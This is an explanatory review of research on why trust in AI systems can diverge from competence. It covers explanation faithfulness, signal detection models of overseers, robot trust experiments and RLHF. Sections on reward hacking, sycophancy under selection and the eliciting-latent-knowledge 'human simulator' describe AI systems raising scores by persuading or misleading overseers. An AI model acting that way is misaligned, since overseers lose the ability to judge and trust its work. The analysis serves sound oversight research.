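# When the parts of an AI system that win trust are not the parts that do the work

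## Trust, competence and how to measure them separately

People often base their trust in an AI system on what it shows them, such as an explanation or a picture of its plan, but the part they see may not be the part that makes the system succeed. In *A tale of two explanations*, Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019) built a robot that opens medicine bottles using a planner, which works out the sequence of actions, and a touch model, which uses the forces on the gripper. People who watched the planner's steps on a screen trusted the robot more than people who saw no explanation, while displaying the forces did not clearly increase trust. Yet on the bottle with the hardest lock, the touch model alone did better than the planner alone.

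This kind of gap matters to overseers, the people or AI models that judge a system's output and decide whether to accept it. An overseer might be a loan officer reading a credit score, or a second AI model that checks the first one's work.

### Trust, reliance and competence

Trust is the overseer's belief that a system is able or right. Researchers usually measure it with a rating. Edmonds and colleagues, for instance, asked people to rate from 0 to 100 how far they trusted a robot to open a bottle. Reliance is what the overseer does, such as accepting an answer or following a recommendation. In *Trust in automation*, a review of research on autopilots, plant controllers and similar machines, Lee and See write that "trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior". In their scheme, a person's beliefs about a machine shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the person acts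 on that intention only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust a controller but have no time to switch it on. The reverse presumably happens too, when a tired reviewer approves work she doesn't much believe in.

A group that reports less trust in a system can still follow its errors more often. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, asked people to sort 15 tweets into offensive and inoffensive, first unaided and then with a classifier's verdict in view. With a classifier that was right 97% of the time, people who saw only its verdicts gave it a higher average trust score (3.0) than people who also saw the decisive words in color (2.7). But the group that saw the colored words switched from a correct answer to the classifier's wrong one in 36% of the possible cases, compared with 6% in the other group.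 These percentages are shaky, because the classifier made only about one mistake in 15 tweets and so gave each person roughly one chance to switch this way. They are still a reason to measure reliance directly rather than infer it from a questionnaire.

Records of ordinary use have the opposite limitation, since they contain behavior but no ratings. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used a language model to classify users' next messages after 489,283 chatbot answers. The classification counted users as accepting an answer if they carried on without a visible check or objection, so it doesn't distinguish those who believed the answer from those who looked it up elsewhere.

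Competence is how often the system succeeds at the task, measured without asking the overseer, for example by checking whether the bottle opened or the answer matches a key. Lee and See call the match between trust and a machine's real capabilities "calibration". Both too much trust and too little have caused problems. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* kept trusting an automated navigation system after it malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

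The last basic term, trust feature, means anything shown to the overseer that may raise trust, such as an explanation, a display, a written rationale or a confident tone. The term applies whether or not the added trust is deserved. A display can reassure people and also tell them something useful, and the component behind it can help the system do its task, as the robot's planner does.

### Experiments that pull them apart

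A correlation between trust and competence is weak evidence that competence causes the trust, because good systems tend to have good displays. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a polished interface. A developer with a large budget can afford both a polished interface and an accurate model, so users who trust polished products will often be right. By the paper's definition, their trust is still unwarranted, because it comes from the interface and would stay the same if someone secretly made the model worse.

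The example suggests an experiment, which Jacovi, Miller and colleagues describe. The experimenter measures trust in the model, changes the model's real ability while leaving everything else alone (by handicapping it, improving it, or replacing it with an oracle that is always right), and measures trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of the trust was warranted. If trust stays the same, it was based on something other than competence.

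The complementary experiment keeps the system fixed and varies the display. Both groups watch the same recordings of a robot, but only one group also sees the robot's plan. The robot's competence is the same for both groups, so any difference in trust comes from the display. This design is more common in research on explanations, partly because it requires few resources. It cannot show how trust would change if the system got better or worse.

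Papenmeier and colleagues varied a classifier's accuracy and its explanations in the same experiment. They paired each of three classifiers, with accuracies of 97%, 76% and 3%, with each of three displays: the words that drove the classification, words picked at random, or no explanation. Average trust ratings depended mainly on accuracy. Every version of the 97% classifier ranked above every version of the 76% one, and the 3% classifier came last whatever the display. Trust is therefore not normally completely separate from competence. However, the participants had just sorted the same tweets themselves, so they could easily spot a bad classifier, which is harder for people overseeing more difficult tasks.

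Neither experiment identifies which part of the system is responsible for its performance. Engineers use ablation for that, removing or disabling one component, running the system again and seeing how much performance drops. Edmonds and colleagues did this by running their robot on the planner alone and on touch alone. Ablation results are harder to interpret when components interact. If two components can stand in for each other, removing either one barely lowers performance, although removing both would ruin it. If each is useless without the other, removing either one ruins performance, and it makes no sense to ask which contributed more. With that caveat, ablation can rank the components of one system by their effect on competence, and switching their displays on and off can rank them by their effect on trust, and the two rankings may differ.

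### Plausible and faithful explanations

Explanations are the trust feature that researchers have studied most closely. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output. An explanation can have either without the other. Suppose a developer adds a second component to justify the first one's decisions, and trains it on justifications that people wrote. Its justifications will read well, but nothing in the training ties them to what the first component did. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

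*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines a plausible explanation more precisely, as one that convinces people of the model's prediction, whether or not the prediction is correct or the explanation is faithful. Asking people to rate explanations therefore measures only plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that raters cannot tell whether an explanation is accurate unless they already know how the model reached its decision, in which case they would not need the explanation.

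Tests of faithfulness have to interfere with the model or its input. In an erasure test, the experimenter deletes the words that an explanation marks as important and checks whether the model's decision changes. Papenmeier and colleagues ran the converse test by cutting each tweet down to its four highlighted words and feeding those back to the classifiers. The classifiers repeated their original decisions 97% to 100% of the time with the supposedly faithful highlights and 72% to 77% of the time with random words, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Faithfulness thus comes in degrees, and Jacovi and Goldberg think that a strictly faithful explanation will probably never be found, since any explanation short enough to read leaves something out.

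The usefulness of an explanation is another separate property. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with the highlights than without them, because sensible-looking highlights would accompany right answers. But the highlights would not explain how the model decided. Better decisions therefore do not prove that an explanation is faithful, and an unfaithful explanation is not necessarily harmful. An explanation's effect on decisions must be measured separately from its faithfulness.

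### Discriminability and criterion

When a display leads an overseer to accept more answers, the change is a benefit if the extra answers are right and a failure of oversight if they are wrong. Signal detection theory, a framework for decisions made on uncertain evidence, provides one number for how well the overseer tells right answers from wrong ones and another for how readily the overseer accepts answers of either kind. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes human monitoring of AI systems as a signal detection task.

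Take a long run of answers whose correctness the experimenter knows. Let H be the share of right answers that the overseer accepts and F the share of wrong answers that the overseer accepts. Then:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z turns a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% gives 0, 84% gives about 1, and 16% gives about −1. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) sets out the calculations for the common experimental designs.

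The formulas model an overseer who forms an impression of how right each answer looks and accepts the answer if that impression is above a threshold. Right answers look better on average, but impressions vary, so some wrong answers look better than some right ones. Discriminability, d', is the distance between the average impression of a right answer and that of a wrong one. The criterion, c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between those averages. At c = 0 the threshold is at the midpoint, and a lower c means the overseer accepts answers more readily. The model assumes that both sets of impressions follow normal curves of equal width, which may not be true of real overseers.

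The sign of c means different things in different studies. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested AI models as overseers and counted rejection as the "yes" response, so a lower c in their results means a greater readiness to reject.

In this invented example, an overseer judges a system's answers first with no display, then with a display that is merely persuasive, and then with an informative one.

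| Display | Right answers accepted (H) | Wrong answers accepted (F) | d' | c | Accuracy if 50% of answers are right | Accuracy if 90% of answers are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 40% | 0.78 | −0.14 | 65% | 69% |
| Persuasive | 85% | 60% | 0.78 | −0.64 | 62.5% | 80.5% |
| Informative | 85% | 40% | 1.29 | −0.39 | 72.5% | 82.5% |

The persuasive display lowers c by half a standard deviation and leaves d' unchanged, so the overseer accepts more answers, both right and wrong, without getting better at telling them apart. The informative display raises d'. With it, the overseer accepts as many right answers as with the persuasive display, but no more wrong ones than before. An experimenter who recorded only how often the overseer accepted right answers would find no difference between the two displays.

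Overall accuracy, the share of answers that the overseer handles correctly, is a poor guide to the difference. When half the answers are right, the persuasive display lowers accuracy from 65% to 62.5%, a drop that a small study could easily miss. When 90% are right, the same display raises accuracy from 69% to 80.5%, even though the overseer catches 40% of the errors instead of 60%. Because right answers are so common in this case, the overseer accepts 135 more of them in a batch of 1,000 and lets through only 20 more errors. At these rates, the persuasive display improves accuracy whenever more than about 57% of the answers are right.

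An overseer who accepted all 1,000 answers unread would score 90%, better than any row of the table. If accuracy is the only measure, then, giving up oversight looks best when the system is reliable. Whether that is a mistake depends on how harmful the errors are. In the 90% case, the persuasive display does net harm only if one missed error is more than 6.75 times as harmful as one needless rejection, which may well be true in medicine or security. A lower criterion for accepting answers can also be sensible. In the model of advice-taking in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), accepting more advice improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person and can worsen them when it is less accurate.

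Real overseers show the same pattern. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 14 AI models judge answers to questions about images, with and without a plausible explanation. The explanations reduced the models' accuracy by less than 2 percentage points on average, but reduced their rejection of wrong answers by 12.5 to 13.8 points. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between people with and without an AI recommendation, but those with one needed less evidence to report a theme. Their criterion was 0.19 to 0.34 lower than that of people working unaided. The shift in criterion is better supported than the lack of a difference in accuracy, because five groups of this size could easily miss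 a modest difference.

### Language models and their training

A language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, in what is called a chain of thought or a reasoning trace. A model's later words depend on its earlier ones, so this reasoning can help produce the answer. Once an overseer reads it, it also becomes one of the parts of the system that can win trust. Chen and colleagues point out that the account an AI system gives of its steps is not necessarily a record of what it did.

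The reader of an AI system's output is often another model, such as an AI judge, which grades the output. Companies use AI judges because AI systems produce work far faster than people can check it. Chen and colleagues list code review, content moderation and compliance review among the uses. Developers also use the grades in training, where they change how the next version of the model behaves.

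A reward model is a network that gives an answer a single score. To build one, developers show people pairs of answers to the same request and ask which is better, then train the network to predict their choices. In the usual version, the predicted probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r is the score. If A scores two points higher than B, the model predicts an 88% chance that a person will prefer A.

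Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses those scores to change the language model. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Many rounds of this create strong optimization pressure, meaning repeated selection or training toward a higher score from the overseer. The comparisons record which answer people preferred but not why, so a confident tone or a tidy explanation can raise the score, as correctness can. In theory, this allows reward hacking, where a model raises its score by exploiting the scorer's errors instead of doing the task better.

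## Why trust and competence could come apart under optimization

### Rewarding what the overseer can measure

Economists studied a version of reward hacking long before language models existed. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers a principal, such as an employer, who pays an agent, such as a worker, for a job with several parts but can measure only some of them. One example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills in order to drill the basic skills on the test.

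In a simple version of the model, the agent has one measured task and one unmeasured task, does some of both even without a bonus, and doesn't mind risk. Let b₁ be the value to the principal of one more unit of measured work, and b₂ the value of one more unit of unmeasured work. Let k be the amount of unmeasured work that the agent drops for each extra unit of measured work. The best bonus per unit of measured work is then:

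bonus = b₁ − k·b₂

If the tasks don't affect each other, k is 0 and the principal should pay the full value of the measured work. If both kinds of work are worth 1 and k is 0.5, the best bonus is 0.5. If the unmeasured work is worth 3 instead, the formula gives −0.5, so the principal would do better to penalize measured output than to reward it. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this reasoning to explain why home renovation contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time. A homeowner can easily measure a delay but not courtesy or attention to detail, and a contractor with a bonus for speed would neglect the qualities that are hard to measure.

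In AI training, the overseer's score plays the role of a worker's bonus. If a confident tone raises the score more easily than a correct answer does, training will probably produce more of that tone.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the economists' model to AI. They assume that an answer has more dimensions of quality than its evaluators score, and that the system divides a fixed amount of effort among all of them. They prove that the system will put less effort into the unscored dimensions than it ideally should, and conclude that reward hacking is structural rather than a bug that developers can fix. But the proof compares the trained system with an ideal division of the same effort, not with the system before training, so it doesn't show that training makes any dimension worse. A system could fall short of that ideal on accuracy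 and still be far more accurate than it was before training, especially if training also increased how much it can do.

### Choosing the highest-scoring answer

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several mechanisms behind it. The most basic one, called regressional, needs only selection, because anyone who picks the options with the highest measured value also picks options whose measurement errors happen to be large and favorable.

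A small model shows how much of a rise in score is real. Suppose an overseer scores each answer as

S = q + p

where q is the answer's quality and p is its persuasiveness, meaning everything that raises the score without making the answer better. Suppose also that q and p are independent and follow normal curves with mean zero and standard deviations σq and σp. The covariance of q with S is then σq², and the variance of S is σq² + σp². For normal variables, the ratio of these two numbers gives the expected quality of an answer with a known score:

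E[q | S] = S · σq² / (σq² + σp²)

The rest of the score is persuasiveness. If quality and persuasiveness have the same standard deviation, half of any high score is quality. If persuasiveness has twice the standard deviation of quality, only a fifth of the score is quality.

Suppose the system writes 16 answers and the overseer keeps the highest-scoring one. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, which gives the following results.

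| Candidates | σq | σp | Average rise in score | Average rise in quality | Average rise in persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 0 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 0 |
| 16 | 1 | 1 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 16 | 1 | 2 | 3.95 | 0.79 | 3.16 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 7.25 | 1.45 | 5.80 |

When persuasiveness varies twice as much as quality, it rises four times as much. The overseer sees a score of 3.95, but quality improves by only 0.79, less than half of what an overseer immune to persuasion would get from the same 16 answers. Quality still rises, and rises further with 1,000 candidates, so inflated persuasiveness does not by itself make the work worse.

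An overseer who knows the two standard deviations can at least correct for the inflation. *Embedded Agency*, a 2019 paper on the theory of rational agents, calls the regressional form the easiest to beat and says to "just use Bayes", which here means multiplying every score by one fifth. The overseer then has an accurate idea of how good the winner is, but the same answer still wins because the multiplication doesn't change the order of the scores. To choose better answers, the overseer needs more information about quality.

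The basic result doesn't depend on normal curves. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives an exact formula for the effect of keeping the highest-scoring of N answers. The average level of any trait changes by N times the covariance between the trait and U^(N−1), where U is the share of the system's answers that score no higher than a given answer. So a trait becomes more common if it is overrepresented among the very highest-scoring answers.

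Sycophancy, in this paper, means agreeing with a user's false belief. Weak optimization pressure increases it if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones, but not if scores reliably track accuracy. The amount of change also depends on how much the system's answers vary to begin with, because a system that almost always corrects the user produces few agreeing answers to select. With the same difference in scores, a system that agrees with a false belief half the time will initially shift about 13 times as fast as one that agrees 2% of the time.

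Average scores can be misleading when optimization is strong. Sycophantic answers might score worse on average but include a few that score extremely well, and selecting only the highest-scoring answers would favor those few.

### When quality falls

Choosing the highest-scoring answer can push average quality below its starting level only if persuasiveness and quality are related. If they are independent, a better answer always has at least as good a chance of winning as a worse one.

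Quality and persuasiveness may be negatively correlated. Careful answers may admit more doubts, for example, and overseers may dislike doubts. If r is the correlation between q and p, selection lowers quality whenever r is below −σq/σp, which can happen only if persuasiveness varies more than quality does. With standard deviations of 1 for quality and 2 for persuasiveness, and a correlation of −0.75, keeping the best of 16 answers raises persuasiveness by 3.12 and lowers quality by 0.62. The score still rises by 2.50, as much as in the case of equal standard deviations, where quality improved by 1.25, so an overseer who saw only the scores could not tell the two cases apart.

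A shared effort budget can have the same effect. Suppose a system has one unit of effort and spends a share x of it on quality and the rest on persuasion, with diminishing returns to both:

q = √x and p = a·√(1 − x)

The score is q + p, where q is quality and p is persuasion, and a measures how much persuasion the system gets for its effort. The score is highest when x, the share of effort spent on quality, is 1/(1 + a²). If a = 2 and the system starts by splitting its effort equally, training for the highest score cuts x from 50% to 20%. Quality falls from 0.71 to 0.45, while the score rises only slightly, from 2.12 to 2.24. If a = 0.5, the same training raises x to 80% and quality to 0.89. Whether training raises or lowers quality depends on whether improving quality or persuasion takes less effort to raise the score.

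Even in the bad case, quality would end up higher than it began if training also increased the system's total effort by a factor of more than 2.5. The budget is probably tighter for some tasks than for others. Under a strict word limit, more reassurance leaves less room for substance, but a system with no limit on its thinking may not face that tradeoff.

Extreme errors are a separate danger. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) show in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the effect of selecting on a score depends heavily on how its errors are distributed. With normally distributed errors, where very large values are extremely rare, they find only a very weak Goodhart effect. Huge errors are more common under a power law, and selecting harder on the score then raises quality at first but later lowers it, until the chosen options are no better than a random pick because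 nearly every top score comes from a huge error. In this setting, even a measure that correlates 0.99 with the true goal can become counterproductive for anyone who selects less than about the top 14% of options.

These errors are independent of quality, so selection only cancels the earlier gain. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also construct a case in which worse options have more extreme errors. In that case, harder selection makes the average outcome worse without limit.

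*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) reaches a similar result for reinforcement learning from human feedback. If a reward model has heavy-tailed errors, a language model can earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than before training, even with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. With light-tailed errors, loosening the penalty lets usefulness grow without limit. The reward models measured in the paper appeared to have light tails, which is somewhat reassuring but is little evidence about other sources of reward.

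Training can also change what the score means. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers may tend to be longer, so a reward model could learn to treat length as a sign of quality. Selection on its scores would then produce answers that are longer but no better. In the small model, length is at first evidence of q but later becomes part of p.

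### When persuasion stays informative

There is an equally good theoretical argument that optimization can leave a persuasive signal intact, or even improve the work behind it. The classic source is Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Spence asks how an employer who can't observe workers' ability could learn about it from their education, when any worker can choose to get educated.

In his example, less able workers produce 1 and more able workers produce 2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else. Getting y units of education costs less able workers y and more able workers y/2. Reaching the threshold raises a worker's pay by 1, so it is worthwhile for less able workers only if y* is below 1, and for more able workers only if y* is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups perfectly, even though every worker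 is trying to get the most pay after the cost of education, and education has no effect on what anyone produces.

The signal is informative because education is harder for one group than for the other. If it were equally hard for both, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing. For an AI system, the corresponding difficulty is how much computation or training it takes to produce a convincing rationale. It may be easier to find a sound argument for a right answer than to argue for a wrong one without the overseer noticing the flaw. If so, training for convincing rationales also favors right answers. A confident tone, however, is probably just as easy to produce whether the answer is right or wrong.

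The spread of language models tested what happens when a signal that once took effort becomes easy to produce. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for one-off tasks. Before language models were widespread, tailoring a proposal to the job was a sign of effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would complete it. An applicant whose proposal was one standard deviation more tailored had the same advantage as one who bid $26 less. After language models spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted successful completion. Using a model fitted to the earlier data, Galdin and Silbert estimate that employers would hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often if they lost the signal entirely.

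*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found that the correlation between tailored cover letters and callbacks on the same platform fell by 52% after the company introduced an AI writing tool. Employers turned instead to work histories, which are harder to fake.

Many real signals are harder to fake than a cover letter that anyone can generate, but easier to fake than the signal in Spence's example. In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) model people who differ both in how they would naturally behave and in how easily they can game a measure. As the rewards for a good result grow, the result reveals more about the ability to game and less about natural behavior. A rationale could therefore be a fair sign of competence when little depends on it but become a poor one under heavy training.

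Signals can also remain useful because they help with the task. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, k is negative if doing more of the measured work makes the unmeasured work easier. The best bonus is then larger than the value of the measured work alone. For example, drilling grammar might make it easier for a teacher to teach essay writing. Similarly, a language model may need to write out its intermediate steps to solve a problem. Rewarding clear steps could then improve its answers, provided the model uses the steps it displays.

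Easy checking helps more directly. If an overseer can run a program's tests or verify each line of a proof, persuasion affects the score less. In the small model, a check that cuts σp from 2 to 1 raises the quality gained by picking the highest-scoring of 16 answers from 0.79 to 1.25. The check can be imperfect, but it has to cover what the overseer cares about. A program can pass every test and still be unsafe if none of the tests covers safety.

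### A reporter that says what people would believe

All of these defenses weaken when a system knows things its overseers cannot find out. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary security system that protects a diamond. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these sequences keep the diamond safe, but others produce an equally reassuring video by replacing the diamond with a fake or tampering with the camera.

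To predict the video after tampering, the system must in some sense represent the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a reporter, a component that uses the system's internal computations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People would train the reporter on simple scenes where they know the right answers, and hope it also answers honestly about scenes too complicated for them to follow.

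At least two reporters would give perfect answers in training. One, the direct translator, converts the system's knowledge into terms people understand. The other, the human simulator, predicts what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions, and gives that as its answer. The two answers are the same in simple scenes, but in complicated scenes only the direct translator reveals tampering that people would miss.

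When the people who label the training data make mistakes, training favors the human simulator. If they mislabel 10 of 1,000 scenes in ways the simulator can predict, the simulator matches all 1,000 labels. The direct translator, which answers honestly, matches only 990, and training penalizes it for answering the other 10 correctly.

This argument describes what training could produce, without evidence that it does. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that a reporter trained on easy questions would learn to translate honestly, since the system already understands the scene. More cameras and more careful people would also reduce the number of scenes in which the two reporters differ. But the example undermines any general assurance that honest reports are easier to produce than false ones. Once a reporter can simulate its overseers, a false report that matches their beliefs may be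 no harder to produce than a true one. Spence's condition would then fail where people most need the signal.

### What training should change in each case

These arguments lead to different predictions about what happens during training. To test them, an experimenter needs tasks with known answers, copies of the system from several stages of training, and overseers who judge a mixture of right and wrong answers from each stage. The predictions in the table are for overseers who keep the same standard throughout. Accuracy is the share of answers the system gets right. As before, d' measures how well overseers tell right answers from wrong ones, and a lower c means they accept answers more readily.

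| What training does | Score | Accuracy | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes more answers right without changing how right or wrong answers look | Rises | Rises | Steady | Steady |
| Makes right answers more convincing than wrong ones, as when good arguments are cheaper to produce for right answers | Rises | Rises | Rises | Steady or slightly lower |
| Makes all answers equally more convincing | Rises | Steady | Steady | Falls |
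| Makes wrong answers convincing faster than right ones, as a human simulator might | Rises | Steady or falls | Falls | Falls |

The score rises in every row, so it can't show which change occurred. Accuracy is more informative, but real training can combine several of these changes. In the small model, quality improved even when persuasiveness accounted for four fifths of the gain in score. An experimenter who finds that accuracy has risen still needs d' and c to know whether overseers have become easier to convince.

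Useful selection can also lower d'. Suppose half of a system's answers are right, and right answers look one standard deviation better on average, so that d' is 1. If an overseer keeps the best-looking of every 16 answers, the share of right answers rises from 50% to about 86%. But d' among the kept answers drops to about 0.55, because a wrong answer is kept only if it looks unusually good. The selection has already used much of the available evidence. A falling d' is a clearer warning when accuracy has barely changed.

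The criterion c may recover if overseers learn from their mistakes. Spence's employers revise their beliefs after seeing how well their recruits work, and overseers who discover that they have accepted bad answers can likewise demand more before accepting the next one. That would raise c again, but overseers would also reject more right answers, and they wouldn't regain a lost ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. An experimenter who measured c only after overseers had adapted could therefore miss the inflation.

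## Experiments with robots that explain themselves

Robots are convenient for testing whether people trust the right parts of a system because their competence is easy to score. A bottle-opening robot, for example, either opens the bottle or fails. Edmonds and colleagues ran both an ablation test and a trust experiment on such a robot. Their study comes close to answering the question, but its results are less clear-cut than their conclusion.

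### How the bottle-opening robot works

The researchers trained the robot on 64 human demonstrations with three medicine bottles. One had no lock, one needed a push and a twist, and one opened only if the person pinched certain points on the lid. A video doesn't show the forces that release a safety cap, so the demonstrators wore a glove with 26 force sensors.

The planner learns only the order of the actions. It treats each action, such as grasp, push or twist, as a word and each demonstration as a sentence, and builds a grammar from these sentences. The grammar assigns a probability to each possible next action, given the actions so far. The planner receives no sensor readings, so it can't detect whether a push has released the cap.

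The touch model uses the forces as input. A gripper and a human hand produce very different readings, so one neural network compresses the state of the human hand into eight numbers, and a second translates the gripper's readings into the same eight numbers. A third network then predicts what a human demonstrator would have done next. Its prediction depends on the current action but not on earlier ones, which makes long sequences difficult.

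An algorithm called a parser looks for the next action that is most probable given both the grammar and the forces. In an illustration from Edmonds and colleagues, the grammar alone gives a 60% chance that a push follows the grasp and a 40% chance that a pinch does. Adding the sensor readings makes grasp-then-pinch about twice as probable as grasp-then-push.

The ablation test compared the planner alone, the touch model alone and the combined system. With each, the robot tried to open the three familiar bottles and two new ones, 31 times per bottle. The combined system succeeded significantly more often than the planner (χ² = 10.09, P = 0.0015) and the touch model (χ² = 13.01, P < 0.001). The planner and the touch model did not differ detectably (χ² = 0.13, P = 0.72). If roughly half of all attempts succeeded, the gaps in success rate would be about 18, 20 and 2 percentage points, respectively.

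The planner and the touch model tied overall, but their results differed by bottle. The planner did slightly better on the familiar bottle without a lock, and the touch model did better on the pinch lock, where the forces carry information that the order of actions doesn't. On the two new bottles, the planner did about as well as before, but the touch model succeeded less often because the forces were unlike those in the demonstrations.

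### Which displays people trusted

For the trust experiment, Edmonds and colleagues recruited 163 students and excluded 13 who failed a check on whether they understood the display of forces. That left 150 people in five groups. Everyone watched the same two videos, one of the robot opening a bottle and one of it failing to. One group saw only the videos. A second also saw the planner's steps as the robot moved, a third saw a picture of the gripper that turned from green to red as the force increased, and a fourth saw both displays. After each video, the fifth group read a short summary of why the robot had succeeded or failed. The researchers wrote these summaries themselves, based on the robot's plan.

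After rating their trust in the robot, participants watched a new video without any panel. The video paused after each action, and participants predicted the robot's next action from eight options. Random guessing would have been right 12.5% of the time.

| What the group saw | Average trust (0–100) | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Video only | 71.7 | 48.1% |
| Video and plan | 81.9 | 64.1% |
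| Video and forces | 75.7 | 54.1% |
| Video, plan and forces | 82.6 | 64.4% |
| Video and text summary | 70.1 | 59.3% |

The plan panel raised trust by 10.2 points compared with the video alone (P = 0.027), and the plan and force panels together raised it by 10.9 (P = 0.019). The force panel alone raised it by 4.0 points, which could be due to chance. Edmonds and colleagues concluded that the components that win the most trust do not necessarily contribute the most to performance.

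This goes beyond the data if it means that the trust ranking and the performance ranking conflict. The planner and the touch model were about equally successful over the five bottles, so there is no overall performance ranking for the trust ratings to contradict. The trust ranking is also uncertain, because Edmonds and colleagues found no significant difference in trust between the plan panel and the force panel. Their published means and standard deviations give t ≈ 1.4 for that comparison, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 points in favor of the force panel to 15 points in favor of the plan panel.

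When one component was added to the other, each made a large difference to performance, but only the planner's panel seems to have made much difference to trust. Adding touch to the planner raised the robot's success rate significantly, and adding the planner to the touch model also raised it. Adding the plan panel to the force panel raised trust by 6.9 points, while adding the force panel to the plan panel raised it by only 0.7 points (t ≈ 0.15 by the same calculation). With 30 people per group, however, the data can't exclude an increase of nearly 10 points from adding the force panel.

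Multiple comparisons are also a problem. Five groups make ten pairs, so a strict correction would require P values below 0.005. None of the differences in trust meets that standard, but two of the differences in prediction do, between the group that saw only the video and the groups that saw the plan panel (P = 0.004) or both panels (P = 0.002).

The panels may also not represent their components equally well. The plan panel showed the planner's decisions, while the force panel showed the readings that go into the touch model but not the action the model predicted from them. A panel that translated the readings into something like "cap still locked, push again" might have won as much trust as the plan panel did. Edmonds and colleagues suspect that people found the forces tedious and got little sense of a robot making rational decisions. The experiment therefore shows that one display of touch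 information was unpersuasive, but not that people undervalue touch.

Still, the pinch lock is an example of the mismatch. An overseer who judged the robot by its displayed plan would have been watching the component that did worse on that lock.

The plan panel did teach people something true about how the robot behaves. Even after the panel was gone, people who had seen it predicted 64% of the robot's later actions, compared with 48% for people who had seen only the videos. Edmonds and colleagues count prediction accuracy as a second measure of trust because, they argue, people trust what they can predict. But someone can confidently predict that a machine will fail. In the study's data, the text summary improved prediction by 11 percentage points (P = 0.036), yet left trust slightly lower than no explanation did.

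Participants also weren't asked to predict whether the robot would succeed, and every video in the prediction phase ended with an open bottle. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether the people who trusted the robot more were also better at recognizing when it would fail, which is what an overseer most needs to know.

### Expressive and official-looking robots

A robot can also win trust by its manner. In *Believing in BERT* (Hamacher, Bianchi-Berthouze and colleagues, 2016), 21 people made a pretend omelet with a humanoid robot that handed them polystyrene eggs. Each person worked with three versions. Version A was silent and made no mistakes. Version B was also silent, but dropped an egg and then tried a different way of handing it over. Version C dropped an egg and tried again in the same way, but it could talk, and after the drop it showed a sad face and apologized.

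On a five-point scale, average trust was 2.57 for A, 2.00 for B and 2.66 for C. B and C made the same mistake, so the difference between them comes mainly from talking and facial expressions. Dropping an egg lowered trust in the silent robot by about half a point, and communication made up the loss. C's rating did not differ significantly from A's, although C was clumsier and took about 50% longer.

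When Hamacher and colleagues asked which robot should get the job, 15 people picked C, six picked A and nobody picked B. The main finding is often reported as people preferring a pleasant robot to an efficient one. The evidence for this is only suggestive, because if people had no preference between A and C, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 6 would occur about 8% of the time. The stakes were also low, and two of the people who chose C said they would reconsider if the task were for work.

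C's speech was also useful. C asked whether people were ready before it released an egg, and one participant said that the voice "stopped me wondering what was happening next". But C's speech recognition failed in at least nine of the 21 sessions. One man chose C even though he had to say yes four times before he got his egg.

One participant told C that it had got the job but then chose A on the questionnaire. Others said they had felt bad about disappointing C. People may rate an expressive system more kindly than they think it deserves, so ratings that developers collect during the interaction may be too high.

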